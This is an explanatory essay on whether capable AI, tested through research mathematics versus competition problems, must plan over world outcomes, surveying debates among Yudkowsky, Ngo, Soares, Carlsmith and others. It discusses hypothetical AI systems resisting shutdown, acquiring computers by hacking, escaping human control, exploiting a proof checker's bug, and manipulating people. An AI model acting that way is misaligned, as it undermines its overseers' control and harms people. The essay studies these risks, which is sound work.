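# Research mathematics and competition problems as tests of whether capable AI needs agentic planning

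## The claim under test, and how research problems differ from competition problems

Mathematical problems are a standard test of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, partly because a computer can often check whether a proof is correct. They also bear on a dispute in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers in the field hold that a system able to do hard intellectual work has to choose its steps by predicting where they lead and favoring some outcomes over others. They warn that such a system would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with nearly any outcome. Others expect that a machine could become extremely good at proving theorems without having aims about anything else.

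*Consequentialist planning* means choosing steps because a model predicts that they lead to a preferred outcome. (It is distinct from the moral theory called consequentialism.) The *consequentialism claim* is that sufficiently capable cognition requires such planning or reliably produces it. Competition problems are a weak test of this claim because someone else has already found the question, narrowed it to a manageable size and checked that an answer exists. In research mathematics, researchers must do much of this work themselves, and AI systems have only recently begun to do any of it.

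### Three versions of the claim

People who argue over the claim often have different theses in mind. The weakest is that capable systems search toward a target, which means they consider candidates, predict what each leads to, and score the results. A chess program, for example, considers legal moves, predicts the positions that follow, and estimates who is winning in each. Raemon, in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, paraphrases a conversation with John Wentworth about why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of the claim, sees such search nearly everywhere. Their example is an AI that only answers questions and is asked for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth thinks the hard part is finding a plan that works, so it makes little difference whether the AI carries out the plan or just prints it.

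A stronger version of the claim is that capable systems plan over long chains of intermediate goals and keep pursuing the target when something goes wrong. Nate Soares (2023) defends roughly this in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. In his behaviorist sense, an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and past many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. A chess program that wins however the opponent plays has a mild form of this wanting, because it steers the board toward checkmate. Soares thinks large, novel engineering projects require far more of it, and he finds it close to a contradiction to imagine an AI succeeding at them otherwise. He adds that the AI's target may not be the one its developers trained it for.

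The version of the claim that matters most for safety is that capable systems plan over *world outcomes*, which include states of the world outside the assigned task, such as resources or other people's actions. In *task-bounded planning*, the system weighs only outcomes inside the task, such as whether a lemma is proved or a case is closed. A system could keep forty lemmas in order for a month and still be task-bounded, so evidence of long chains of steps does not show that a system plans over world outcomes.

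Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, distinguishes the conditions an AI would have to meet before it sought power in the way that worries people. It has to be able to plan, and planning has to drive its behavior in the case at hand, which the ability alone doesn't guarantee. It has to stick to its plan and consider options such as escaping human control. It also has to care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes left to finish a coding task might in principle benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it may not have time.

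Working on mathematics does not guarantee that an AI's planning stays within the task. One commenter on Raemon's post says chess programs behave well because their programmers can specify every possible move and allow no other actions. Another imagines an AI that can suggest anything that would help a player beat a grandmaster. The AI has information about an affair, so it advises the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, and the grandmaster then tries to lose. A theorem prover that can output only proof steps is like the ordinary chess program, but one with internet access, a budget and people to write to has many more possible actions.

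### Requiring planning and producing it

Each version of the claim can be read in two ways, either that capable work requires planning or that training for capable work reliably produces planning. A single system that does the work without planning refutes the first reading but is only weak evidence against the second, which allows for exceptions. Finding planning inside a successful system supports the second reading but doesn't establish the first, because a system without planning might have done just as well.

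Richard Ngo, whose discussions with Yudkowsky prompted Raemon's post, evidently wrote the reply that draws this distinction. He agrees that more agentic systems would do the tasks better, but argues that they are not necessary for doing the tasks very well, so nobody should be confident that selecting for very good performance will produce them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it does not show that the tendency to produce them is weak. Training may find an unnecessary method because it is easy to find, and Wentworth argues in the same post that consequentialism is a relatively simple and effective way of reaching goals.

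Carlsmith expects AI agents that plan toward real-world outcomes to be the default, mainly because companies want AI employees and are building toward them. He thinks some of the dangerous traits could also arise without anyone intending them, even in a model trained only to predict text. But he doubts that useful intellectual work requires these traits, and thinks people can likely get a large amount of it from AI systems that lack them.

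Ngo's reply also shows that the claim lacks a threshold for when dangerous agency becomes unavoidable. He reruns the argument about curing cancer with other tasks: beating a grandmaster at chess, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about the prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, and eventually taking over the galaxy. The argument fails for chess, he guesses that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis, and he is willing to grant it for the galaxy. Because the argument has the same form each time, its form cannot show where the threshold lies. Another commenter suggests that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world, which would let a safe system solve the Riemann hypothesis despite its difficulty. Ngo asks why the danger should not begin at half that difficulty, or at ten times it. A third participant concedes that nobody knows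 the threshold. A defender of the claim can therefore answer almost any success in mathematics by raising the threshold, unless the two sides agree beforehand on what a given kind of work ought to require.

### One question, set twice

A *competition problem* is a precisely stated problem with a known short solution, set for a timed contest such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, held annually for school students. One problem in that style is to prove that for any twelve numbers $x_1, \dots, x_{12}$, each $+1$ or $-1$, there is a step size $d$ for which the running total $x_d + x_{2d} + x_{3d} + \dots$ reaches $2$ or $-2$ at some point.

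Suppose it never does. After an even number of terms the total is even, so it has to be 0. So for every step size, the second term cancels the first, the fourth cancels the third, and so on. Take $x_1 = +1$ (if it is $-1$, flip every sign). Steps of size 1 and 2 give $x_2 = -1$, $x_4 = +1$ and $x_3 = -1$. Steps of size 3 give $x_6 = +1$, and steps of size 6 give $x_{12} = -1$. But $x_6 = +1$ also forces $x_5 = -1$, which forces $x_{10} = +1$, then $x_9 = -1$, and steps of size 3 now give $x_{12} = +1$, a contradiction. The statement is false with eleven signs, and whoever set the problem knew that twelve was the right number.

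An *open problem* is a stated question with no solution known to those who list it. The exercise becomes what was long an open problem if the row of signs is infinite and the number 2 is replaced by any bound. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked in the 1930s whether the running totals must then exceed every bound. (An *Erdős problem* is a question that he posed, usually one that Thomas Bloom catalogues on erdosproblems.com.) In 2010 an open online collaboration called Polymath5 failed to prove that they must, but showed in essence that it was enough to prove it for sequences with a special multiplicative structure. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa settled the next bound by computer. They showed that a row of 1,160 signs can keep every total between $-2$ and $2$, but a longer row cannot. Their proof file was about 13 gigabytes. Terence Tao proved the full statement in 2015,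 after Uwe Stroinski, a reader of his blog, suggested a link with something else Tao was working on. Tao's theorem is more general than Erdős's question, because it also holds when the signs are replaced by arrows of length one pointing in any direction.

The two versions of the question differ on six points, and the differences are typical.

| | Competition problem | Research problem |
|---|---|---|
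| Who chose the question | A committee, which tested and polished it | The researcher, or an earlier mathematician who could not answer it |
| Does a solution exist? | Yes, and a short one | Nobody knows; the statement may be false |
| Length of work | Hours (three problems in four and a half hours at the Olympiad) | Weeks to decades, often with several people |
| May the statement change? | No | Yes, and changing it is often how the work advances |
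| What counts as success | A complete proof, which graders mark for points | A correct proof that others find new and worth having; partial results count |
| Are new concepts needed? | Almost never | Sometimes |

Contests offer little evidence about whether capable systems need long chains of intermediate goals, because the work is short. Contestants also know that a short solution exists, so they can drop any approach that needs advanced theory and never have to decide whether the problem deserves another year.

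Researchers can change the statement they are trying to prove, which makes it hard to trace where a goal came from. Polymath5 turned to a different statement from Erdős's because its members expected the change to help, and Tao then proved a broader one. Each time, someone had to choose one replacement over others. Erdős problems test this ability only in part, because Erdős supplied the question and an AI system may solve one without showing that it can choose what to prove.

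Proof alone is also a poor measure of success in research. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) observes that a computer or a monkey could start from the axioms and apply the rules of deduction for ever. It could even settle "open problems" if it first conjectured every proposition in alphabetical order. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) illustrates how fast a mechanical process can produce true propositions, hardly any of them worth reading. If we start with $k$ propositions, join every pair with "and", and repeat the step on the results, we have roughly $k^{2^j}$ propositions after $j$ rounds. Ten true propositions therefore become about $10^{32}$ true ones in five rounds.

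Their ten criteria for an agent that discovers mathematics on its own therefore go well beyond proof. The agent has to propose new theorems and definitions, select a few as interesting, explain the selection, and produce a research program as well as individual proofs. An Olympiad exam tests little on that list beyond the requirement that proofs be verifiable. Litt judged in September 2026 that AI systems arguably still did worse than people at asking questions and at *theory building*, which means creating definitions, methods and general results that organize many problems at once. He also thought it unwise for mathematicians to reorganize their profession around that gap, because the systems are improving so quickly.

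### Proof checkers and scaffolds

A *verifier* is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed proof or construction. A few lines of code that add up the totals are enough to check Konev and Lisitsa's row of 1,160 signs. A common verifier for proofs is *Lean*, a programming language in which a person or an AI model writes out a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Writing a statement or proof in such a language is called *formalization*, and people working in Lean can build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and results. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the statement as written, but someone still has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended claim.

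Verifiers matter to the dispute because they define success entirely within the task. Developers can score many attempts automatically, and the system being trained does not need to model anything beyond the proof. Few other sciences allow this, so task-bounded planning is more likely to suffice in mathematics than almost anywhere else.

A *scaffold* is the software around a model that prompts it, stores its work, calls tools and determines what runs next. A simple one might prompt a language model to split a theorem into lemmas, request a Lean proof of each, send back the error messages, and keep the proofs that pass. The whole system works through a long chain of intermediate goals, although the scaffold may give the model only one lemma at a time. Soares's behaviorist test could easily give different results for the whole system and for the model alone.

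### The 2025 Olympiad

Barkeshli and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal performance on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Few people ever reach that standard. According to Litt, AI systems could not reliably add two numbers only a couple of years earlier.

A defender of the consequentialism claim could accept these results. Olympiad problems call for search toward a target, which is the weak version of the claim, and a few hours of search is far from the projects Soares has in mind. He had already allowed that even chess involves a mild form of wanting. A doubter could also accept the results, since the systems had done very hard intellectual work on problems sealed off from the rest of the world. Nothing in a score suggests planning over world outcomes, because scores record only answers and the two sides disagree about the process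 that produces them. According to Litt, AI systems now also resolve major open questions on their own. Both sides would find that harder to reconcile with their views, because nobody had checked in advance that those questions had an answer within reach.

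## The argument that research requires planning over outcomes, and the replies to it

The fullest statement of the argument comes from a series of text conversations in late 2021, which Ngo and Yudkowsky began in September with Soares moderating. They debated whether an AI could safely perform what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, an action drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that it ruled out very little. They kept returning to theorem proving because Ngo thought it was the clearest case of hard thinking that might be safe.

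Yudkowsky asked readers not to call anything in the conversation his main argument, since he had picked his points to suit Ngo's questions. Nobody in it listed premises, either. But his points, together with Soares's writing and a later defense by the AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen, add up to something like this:

1. Faced with a truly new problem, a solver cannot rely on memory. It has to search, choosing steps for the results it expects from them.
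2. A hard problem contains many different subproblems, and training will find one set of general methods for all of them before it finds a separate method for each.
3. Methods that general also work outside the subject in which the system learned them, including on machines and people.
4. A system with such methods will use them on whatever blocks its task, even when the obstacle lies outside the task.
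5. Training does not reliably give the system the aim its developers intended, and a system that is good at getting around obstacles will also get around attempts to correct it.

If all five hold, an AI capable of research will by default plan over world outcomes that nobody chose for it. The claim is limited to the default case because, as Yudkowsky told Ngo, almost nothing is necessary across all possible minds, and he was predicting what the first workable methods would produce. His prediction would be in doubt only if developers kept producing research systems that lacked such planning without trying to avoid it.

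### New problems and search

Yudkowsky describes search in deliberately general terms. A function $R$ gives the result of each possible input $x$, a function $S$ scores that result, and the solver has to find an $x$ for which $S(R(x))$ is high. In a proof attempt, $x$ might be a lemma, $R(x)$ the state of the proof once the lemma is available, and $S$ an estimate of how close that state is to a finished proof. "Human math is very much about goals," he told Ngo, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones.

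If an answer already exists, an AI can recall it instead of searching for a solution. In a later conversation, published in February 2022, Ngo and Yudkowsky imagined a language model that could hold its own in debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether the model had read its points somewhere on the internet. If it had, he thought its skill in debate had nothing to do with science. Ngo pointed out that this view was hard to test, because Yudkowsky did not trust peer review either, so a well-reviewed paper by an AI would not have impressed him. Testing is easier in mathematics, because a computer can check an AI's proof of an open problem and people can search the literature for an earlier proof. If they find one, the AI may only have remembered it.

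Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, explains why discovery in particular seems to need search. Suppose we want to design a nanoscale robot that requires insights nobody has yet. The system has to decide what to think about next. It might reread an article, or take a detour to learn more boron chemistry because the design has stalled on it, and it has to notice which detours are helping. Byrnes concludes that only something agent-like that is trying to produce the design will ever succeed. The system can do all of this without acting in the outside world.

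Mathematics fits this description even better than chemistry, because nearly all of a mathematician's steps are internal, such as trying small cases, weakening a hypothesis, looking for a counterexample, or giving up. When Polymath5 turned to sequences with a multiplicative structure, its members were choosing where to look. Making conjectures and working on open problems that have resisted the standard methods should therefore test Byrnes's point better than any exam.

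Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks AI can contribute to science without being an agent. His proposed "Scientist AI" would generate theories that might explain the available data, weigh each by its probability, and use the weighted theories to answer questions. In outline, it would compute

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, data}) = \sum_{\text{theories}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, theory}) \, P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}).$$

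The formula doesn't depend on what people will do with the answer, so it creates no incentive to distort it. A mathematician could ask the system how likely a conjecture is to be true, or how likely a lemma is to help. But no computer can sum over all possible theories, so the system has to search for promising ones, and deciding where to search is the directed exploration that Byrnes describes. Much of Bengio's argument still holds, because a search for probable theories can be task-bounded.

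Ngo had suggested something similar in the 2021 dialogue, a planner that only solves hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky granted that it might be somewhat safer, but thought it was "one line of outer shell command" away from the dangerous version, since anyone could give it the real world as its hypothetical. That is a good reply about a general planner, but it is much weaker against a program that accepts only formal statements about, say, prime numbers, because nobody can describe the real world to it.

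Yudkowsky also allowed that new problems might be solved by less worrying means. He could imagine a "shallow mind" that proves the ABC conjecture, a famous statement about the prime factors of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. It would learn a vast number of fairly simple proof patterns through self-play and search very deeply, without grasping mathematics as abstractly as people do. An outer program, like the one in DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero, could direct the search. He was not sure that any of this would work, but he did not rule it out. A new proof therefore shows that something searched, which is enough for the first premise, but not that the search resembled a human mathematician's or even took place inside the model.

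Soares, in his notes on the dialogue, argues that the danger lies in the plan itself, whatever kind of mind produced it. A plan that makes its owner rich in almost any circumstances has to include ways of spotting competitors, exploiting their weak points and recovering from setbacks. Such a plan would be alarming even if it had come out of a time machine. This reasoning does not apply to proofs, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not steer events, and its steps stay valid whatever anyone does in response. Any danger from research mathematics would have to come from the system that finds the proofs, or from the plans for running a long project among funders and rivals.

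### One general method or many separate ones

Even if research requires search, many narrow programs could do the searching. Yudkowsky expects something more unified because he thinks hard problems consist of many subproblems. He told Ngo that the easy way to solve them all is with patterns of thought that overlap and fit together. He expects most training processes to come across such patterns before they find a separate solution to each subproblem.

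Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to be a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One service might design a circuit, another might test it, and others might build new services. Together they could do anything that a single superintelligent agent could do, but no component would need a long-term goal, and people could compare competing proposals before acting on any. On this view, the general ability to develop new skills belongs to the whole system and its human users rather than to a single agent.

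Some mathematics is already done by combining narrow services. One program searches the literature, another does algebra, and Lean checks the result. But a person or another program still has to decide which service to call next and when to change the question. If people decide, the services have not done research in the full sense, and if a program decides, any general planning is likely to be in that program. Long proofs that mix different kinds of work are the most informative cases, because they should include steps that no tool in a fixed, narrow set can do.

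Yudkowsky also expects unity because of what he calls coherence. Suppose someone trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. They end up where they started, but with one less apple. Theorems show that, under certain assumptions, an agent that never loses in this way acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Yudkowsky also sees coherence in arithmetic, where a long calculation passes through many separate thoughts and, if each is sound, the result is still true and still about numbers. Soares compares a working plan to a laser, in which all the light waves are in step. He adds that the theorems do not determine which outcome the plan aims for.

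Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, replies that coherence theorems by themselves do not imply goals in any worrying sense. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which the system behaves that way and 0 to every other history. This is true even of a robot that only twitches or a prover that only prints the next lemma. To conclude that a coherent system is dangerous, one must also assume that its utility function concerns something simple about the future, such as how many resources the system controls. But the argument was meant to establish that capable systems have preferences like that.

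Shah accepts that a system with weak goals may face pressure to develop stronger ones, though he is unsure how much. He thinks the weak step in the argument is the one from being intelligent to having goals at all. He also asks why a system that is effective at reaching outcomes should consider every possible action, when it could stick to the actions of one domain.

Both sides could be right about a long mathematical project. A month's work can end in a theorem only if its definitions stay fixed and its lemmas fit together, so success is evidence of coherence. But a system that plans only within the task could have all the coherence the proof needs.

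### From handaxes to theorems

Ngo and Yudkowsky spent most effort on whether methods that work in mathematics would also work on people. Yudkowsky compares building a system whose methods work only in mathematics to building one that drives red cars well but cannot drive blue ones. One might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability. As evidence, he points out that people can design cars even though evolution gave their brains areas for vision and movement but no "Car Design Cortex". He argues that mathematicians prove theorems by reusing abilities that evolved for chipping stone handaxes and dealing with other humans. He thinks anyone who understood how that reuse works would find it more plausible that a theorem prover could learn to make handaxes and manipulate people.

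One reader of the dialogue asked whether we could have observed anything other than general minds doing mathematics. Our ancestors gained no evolutionary advantage from proving theorems, so any creature that evolved as we did and now proves theorems must be using abilities that evolved for other purposes. We would see this whether or not a mind could specialize in mathematics. The human case shows that one kind of general mind can do mathematics, but not how many other kinds of mind could.

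The human example also shows transfer in only one direction. Humans went from a world of objects and rivals to a narrow formal subject. A system trained only on formal proofs would have to go the other way, with no information about rivals. Ngo had roughly such a system in mind, with one program setting theorems and another proving them. The reply does not help much with language models, though, because they are trained on human writing, including a great deal about persuasion, money and computers, before anyone trains them on proofs.

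Ngo's own objection is that evolution selected human brains very little for science and a great deal for surviving and competing, so it should be easier to build an Einstein-level scientist than an Einstein-level conqueror. In his comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, he imagines watching evolution from outside and asking whether the first animals to take over the world will already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans had not, because their intelligence, though general, is skewed more toward building civilizations than toward number theory. An AI might have the opposite balance of strengths. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that the science is easier, but he thinks people who do not know what the two abilities share will always overestimate how far they can push one without getting the other.

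The dialogue itself contains some evidence of narrow success. Yudkowsky had expected since 2008 that superintelligent systems would be able to solve protein folding. He admits that he could not have predicted that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for the task, would do it in 2021 with much less than human generality. On the other side, he cites John von Neumann, a mathematician of broad interests who had opinions about politics and helped develop the theory of utility. One could answer with Erdős, who lived out of a suitcase and gave nearly all his time to mathematics, though neither biography is strong evidence either way.

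Ngo proposed a more useful measure, which compares how much extra reward a system gets from modeling people with how much it gets from improving at its task. Yudkowsky objected that natural selection never rewarded humans for building nuclear power plants. He argued that it rewarded them for making handaxes and scheming against one another, and that the genes this favored also made them able to build power plants. A system can therefore gain a skill that was never directly rewarded, so a low score on Ngo's measure is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that the system won't learn to model people.

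In mathematics, the measure separates kinds of work that people usually group together. A prover gains almost nothing from understanding people when Lean checks its proofs. That understanding becomes useful when mathematicians judge whether a definition is fruitful or a question is interesting. Theory building and the choice of questions should therefore be better tests of this premise than proving.

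Yudkowsky made a similar distinction. He called general science "significantly thornier" than theorem proving because people have to understand and judge the results, and because the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and may have to design experiments. He expected dangerous generalization to appear at a higher level of skill in systems trained on theorem proving than in those trained on science, so an excellent prover with no goals about the world would not surprise him much. He made a bolder prediction in the later conversation. Ngo had suggested that training could produce good scientific ability without much general intelligence, and Yudkowsky suspected that such training would stop producing gains before it reached the level of even a poor human scientist. Research mathematics could count against that prediction, but only if the successful systems turned out to be poor at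 everything else.

### From the task to the world

Having general methods does not by itself mean using them on obstacles outside the task. Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott discuss the step from one to the other in an unfinished dialogue on what MacDermott calls context-dependent goals. Their example is an AI that carries out a six-month machine learning research project. MacDermott asks whether it could be a machine for executing research projects that uses the computers its developers gave it and sees no reason to hack into a server for more, even though it could.

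Gillen describes a spectrum of programs, from one that repeats a memorized sequence of actions to one that chooses every action by reasoning backward from a target outcome. Programs in between have memorized patterns, and the more abstract the patterns, the more unfamiliar the situations they can handle. He claims that research-level generality pushes a system toward the planning end. Researchers constantly have to notice what knowledge they are missing, find it, and use it to continue. To work on unsolved problems, an AI must have learned this habit across thousands of varied cases, and Gillen sees no reason why the habit should fail when the missing thing is computing power.

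MacDermott replies that a system can know about many things without planning over all of them. For example, it might search ahead in chess but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard. Greater competence also doesn't have to come from more planning. If a chess program keeps the same search procedure but gets a better learned sense of which positions are good, it wins more often, even though its search is no more goal-directed than before. He expects AI systems to improve mostly in this way, by storing more useful habits that add up to goal-directed behavior in the areas where they trained.

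Knowledge inside a language model can also be patchy. MacDermott mentions the *reversal curse*, in which a model may name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Such a system might never connect a stalled experiment with what it knows about breaking into servers. Gillen accepts that some facts are hard for a system to retrieve, but he expects the procedure of looking for them to generalize, since it does not depend on the particular fact.

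Gillen and MacDermott came closest to a testable disagreement when Gillen compared how far different steps were from the training data. He said that in any really novel six-month project, he could find more than ten steps that were less like anything in training than acquiring extra processors would be. He argued that a system capable of those steps should also be able to acquire the processors. MacDermott had no refutation, though neither of them could define "less like". I think distance may be the wrong thing to measure, because the mathematics of a proof idea can be very far from the training data even if coming up with it is the same kind of act as coming up with any other proof idea.

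MacDermott then argued that training can shape behavior without working through goals. His example was an AI that simply stops thinking of certain strategies because its trainers reward it for doing research in the style of a particular scientist. Gillen expected the restriction to wear off, because after six months of reading other people's work, the AI might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas and set out to correct this. He agreed that a model that learns to answer one specific word with that same word and nothing else would probably bypass its usual reasoning in that case.

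Gillen's argument relies on a habit found in research mathematics, that of looking outside the proof for whatever is missing. A mathematician who lacks a lemma searches the literature, runs a computation or asks a colleague, going a little further outside the proof each time. A system that does the first two has the habit. Whether it would also ask for a larger budget, or take one, depends on its inclinations, which both men agreed were what they meant to discuss. Gillen makes a good case that a research AI could work out how to get more computers, but a weaker case that it would try.

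The difficulty of the problem also matters. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* observes that people who had to beat a strong chess player by any means would get hold of Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, rather than study chess. But the same commenter thinks that someone with enough resources for the problem simply solves it. If so, a system that proves a theorem comfortably within its budget provides little evidence about this premise, and a better test is a system that is stuck and has internet access.

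Byrnes describes the same gap when he distinguishes internal from external steps. A planner trying to understand boron chemistry might read an article, which is harmless, or seize computers, which is not. He says there would be little to worry about if an AI kept to internal steps, but as far as he knows, nobody can build a powerful agent that is certain to do so. A prover that can output only proof steps comes close to offering that guarantee, but it lacks some of what a researcher needs.

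Training an AI on short tasks might also restrain it. Ngo imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days that loses track of what it is doing if it runs for a month. Yudkowsky recalled a language model trained on passages of around 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) that then coped with about 4,000. An AI trained on proofs that take an afternoon might likewise stay on task for longer than anyone intended, and mathematical projects that run for weeks would show whether it does.

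### Who sets the target

The last premise is about which goals a persistent system pursues. Soares argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that humans wanted food, warmth and admiration, and that pursuing these once led to having many descendants. The invention of birth control showed that humans had never been aiming at descendants as such. He expects that a trained AI will likewise want things other than what it was trained for, and that it will treat developers who try to switch it off as another obstacle, which it will be very good at overcoming.

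A review posted below the essay, whose writer refers to one of Byrnes's posts as their own, objects that Soares never discusses the known ways disaster might be avoided. An AI might want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and integrity could take priority when the two conflict. Developers might design the AI's desires so that turning on people never appeals to it, though the reviewer is skeptical that this would work in practice. Or people could choose not to build AIs that pursue long projects on their own, and stay involved at each stage. The reviewer agrees with Soares that skill at long tasks and goal-directed behavior are the same thing, but does not think this shows that disaster is coming.

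Proving a stated theorem hardly tests this premise, because the checker accepts a proof of that theorem and nothing else. A prover that learned to exploit a bug in the checker would be a small example of the mismatch Soares has in mind. Choosing what to prove is a better test. No checker can certify that a question is worth asking, so developers would probably have to reward the system when mathematicians approve of its choices. Yudkowsky told Ngo that an AI selected for getting humans to press "approve" is still searching for a path to an outcome. Here the outcome is the mathematicians' behavior, which lies outside the mathematics.

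## How mathematicians describe research, compared with models of planning

For more than a century, mathematicians have written about how they found their theorems, and much of what they describe does not sound like planning. Poincaré had an important idea while stepping onto a bus, and Grothendieck compared his method to a rising tide. Whether such accounts count against the consequentialism claim depends on what planning involves, and AI research has three standard models of planning.

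### Three models of planning

*Means-ends analysis* is the method of the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks the most important difference, and looks in a table for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a father who has to get his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car reduces, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but he has to tell the shop that he needs one, so he looks for a telephone. The program's inputs are a description of the goal, a way of detecting differences, and the table.

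*Look-ahead search* works forward from the present state. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ produces from state $s$, a search that looks $d$ steps ahead gives $s$ the value

$$V_d(s) = \max_a V_{d-1}(T(s,a)), \qquad V_0(s) = v(s).$$

Here $v$ is a *value function*, an estimate of how promising a state is. The planner takes the action that leads to the best value and searches again from there. Its inputs are a list of possible actions, the model $T$ and the function $v$. It relies on $v$ because it can seldom search all the way to the end. With 35 options at each step, there are about 1.5 million sequences of four steps. A mathematician can introduce any lemma, so the list of possible actions is infinite, and something other than the search has to suggest which lemmas to consider.

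In *hierarchical planning*, the planner settles the outline before the details. It starts with the overall task, a library of ways to split tasks, and a list of basic steps. To prove a statement for every whole number $n$, it might choose induction, which leaves two subgoals, proving the case $n = 1$ and showing that each case implies the next. It keeps splitting subgoals until it can do every piece directly. When a piece fails, it goes back to an earlier choice and tries another. Long research projects look most like this, though problems often remain open because every known way of splitting them has failed.

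In all three models, someone else supplies the goal. The planner may create many subgoals, but only to serve that goal, and it never decides that the goal itself was a mistake.

### What mathematicians remember

George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945) comes closest to these models. It divides the work into understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out and looking back, and it suggests questions to ask, such as whether one knows a related problem. Its similarity to means-ends analysis is weak evidence that people think this way, because Newell, who helped develop that method, had taken Pólya's courses as a student. Pólya also observed that a more ambitious statement can be easier to prove, which he called the inventor's paradox. This fits the models badly, because a program that measures its distance from the goal would normally count a move to a more ambitious statement as a step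 backward.

Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying at about 11 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. He began with $n = 3$ and narrowed the problem to showing that two consecutive cubes never differ by a cube. The differences between the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 are 7, 19, 37, 61. Taking differences again gives 12, 18, 24, and a third time gives 6, 6. He found by experiment that repeatedly taking differences of $n$th powers always leads to a constant row of $n!$, the product of the numbers from 1 to $n$.

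A hierarchical planner could have made the first two moves. After that he followed a pattern because it felt like progress, although following it brought him no nearer to Fermat's theorem. Years later, when teachers introduced difference sequences, he understood them better because of this work. A planner whose value function measured only progress toward Fermat's theorem would have had no reason to spend those hours on the pattern.

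Henri Poincaré gave the best-known account in a 1908 lecture in Paris. He had spent two weeks trying to prove that a certain kind of function, later called Fuchsian, could not exist. One night, black coffee kept him awake, and he felt ideas collide until pairs locked together. By morning he had shown that some of these functions did exist. Later, as he boarded a bus on a geological excursion, it came to him that the transformations behind them were those of non-Euclidean geometry. He carried on with his conversation and checked the idea when he got home.

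Poincaré proposed that the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations of ideas, and that only those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness. This resembles look-ahead search in that something generates candidates and something scores them, although the score is beauty instead of nearness to a goal. Jacques Hadamard collected similar reports in 1945 and described four stages: preparation, incubation (a period away from the problem), illumination and verification. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod pooled laboratory studies in 2009 and found that, on average, breaks help people solve problems. But a break might help because people forget a bad approach, without any unconscious search.

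Beauty is also an unreliable way to score theories. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Terence Tao*, Tao retells how Kepler fitted the five Platonic solids between the spheres of the six known planets, a theory that Kepler found absolutely beautiful but that was wrong. Scoring theories by accuracy would have failed too. Patel notes that Copernicus's circular orbits around the sun predicted the planets less well than Ptolemy's Earth-centered model. Somebody had to keep working on the less accurate theory, and a planner could do this only if its value function already reflected whatever made the theory worth keeping.

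Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s, planned at least some of his research, but his metaphors for it seem to describe the opposite of planning. In his memoir *Récoltes et Semailles* he says that one can open a nut with a hammer and chisel, or leave it in water until the shell softens and opens under the hand. He preferred the second way, which he also compared to a sea that rises without visible effort until it covers the rock. In practice this meant building general theory until the theorem became easy. Much of that theory was meant for a definite target, a set of statements about counting solutions to equations that André Weil had conjectured. Grothendieck had even laid out a route to the last of them through what he called the standard conjectures, though Pierre Deligne proved it in 1974 by another route.

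### When the goal turns out to be false

Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, first published in 1963 and 1964, provides fuller evidence against fixed goals. In it, a teacher and his students discuss a claim about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The claim, known as Euler's formula, is that $V - E + F = 2$, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$.

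The teacher presents a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy, treating the cube as hollow and made of rubber. Cutting out one face leaves 8 corners, 12 edges and 5 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces is $8 - 12 + 5 = 1$. The teacher then stretches the rest flat and draws a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total is still $8 - 17 + 10 = 1$. Next, the teacher removes the triangles from the outside, one at a time and in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or a corner, two edges and a face, and neither changes the total. The last triangle has $3 - 3 + 1 = 1$, and putting back the missing face makes the total 2.

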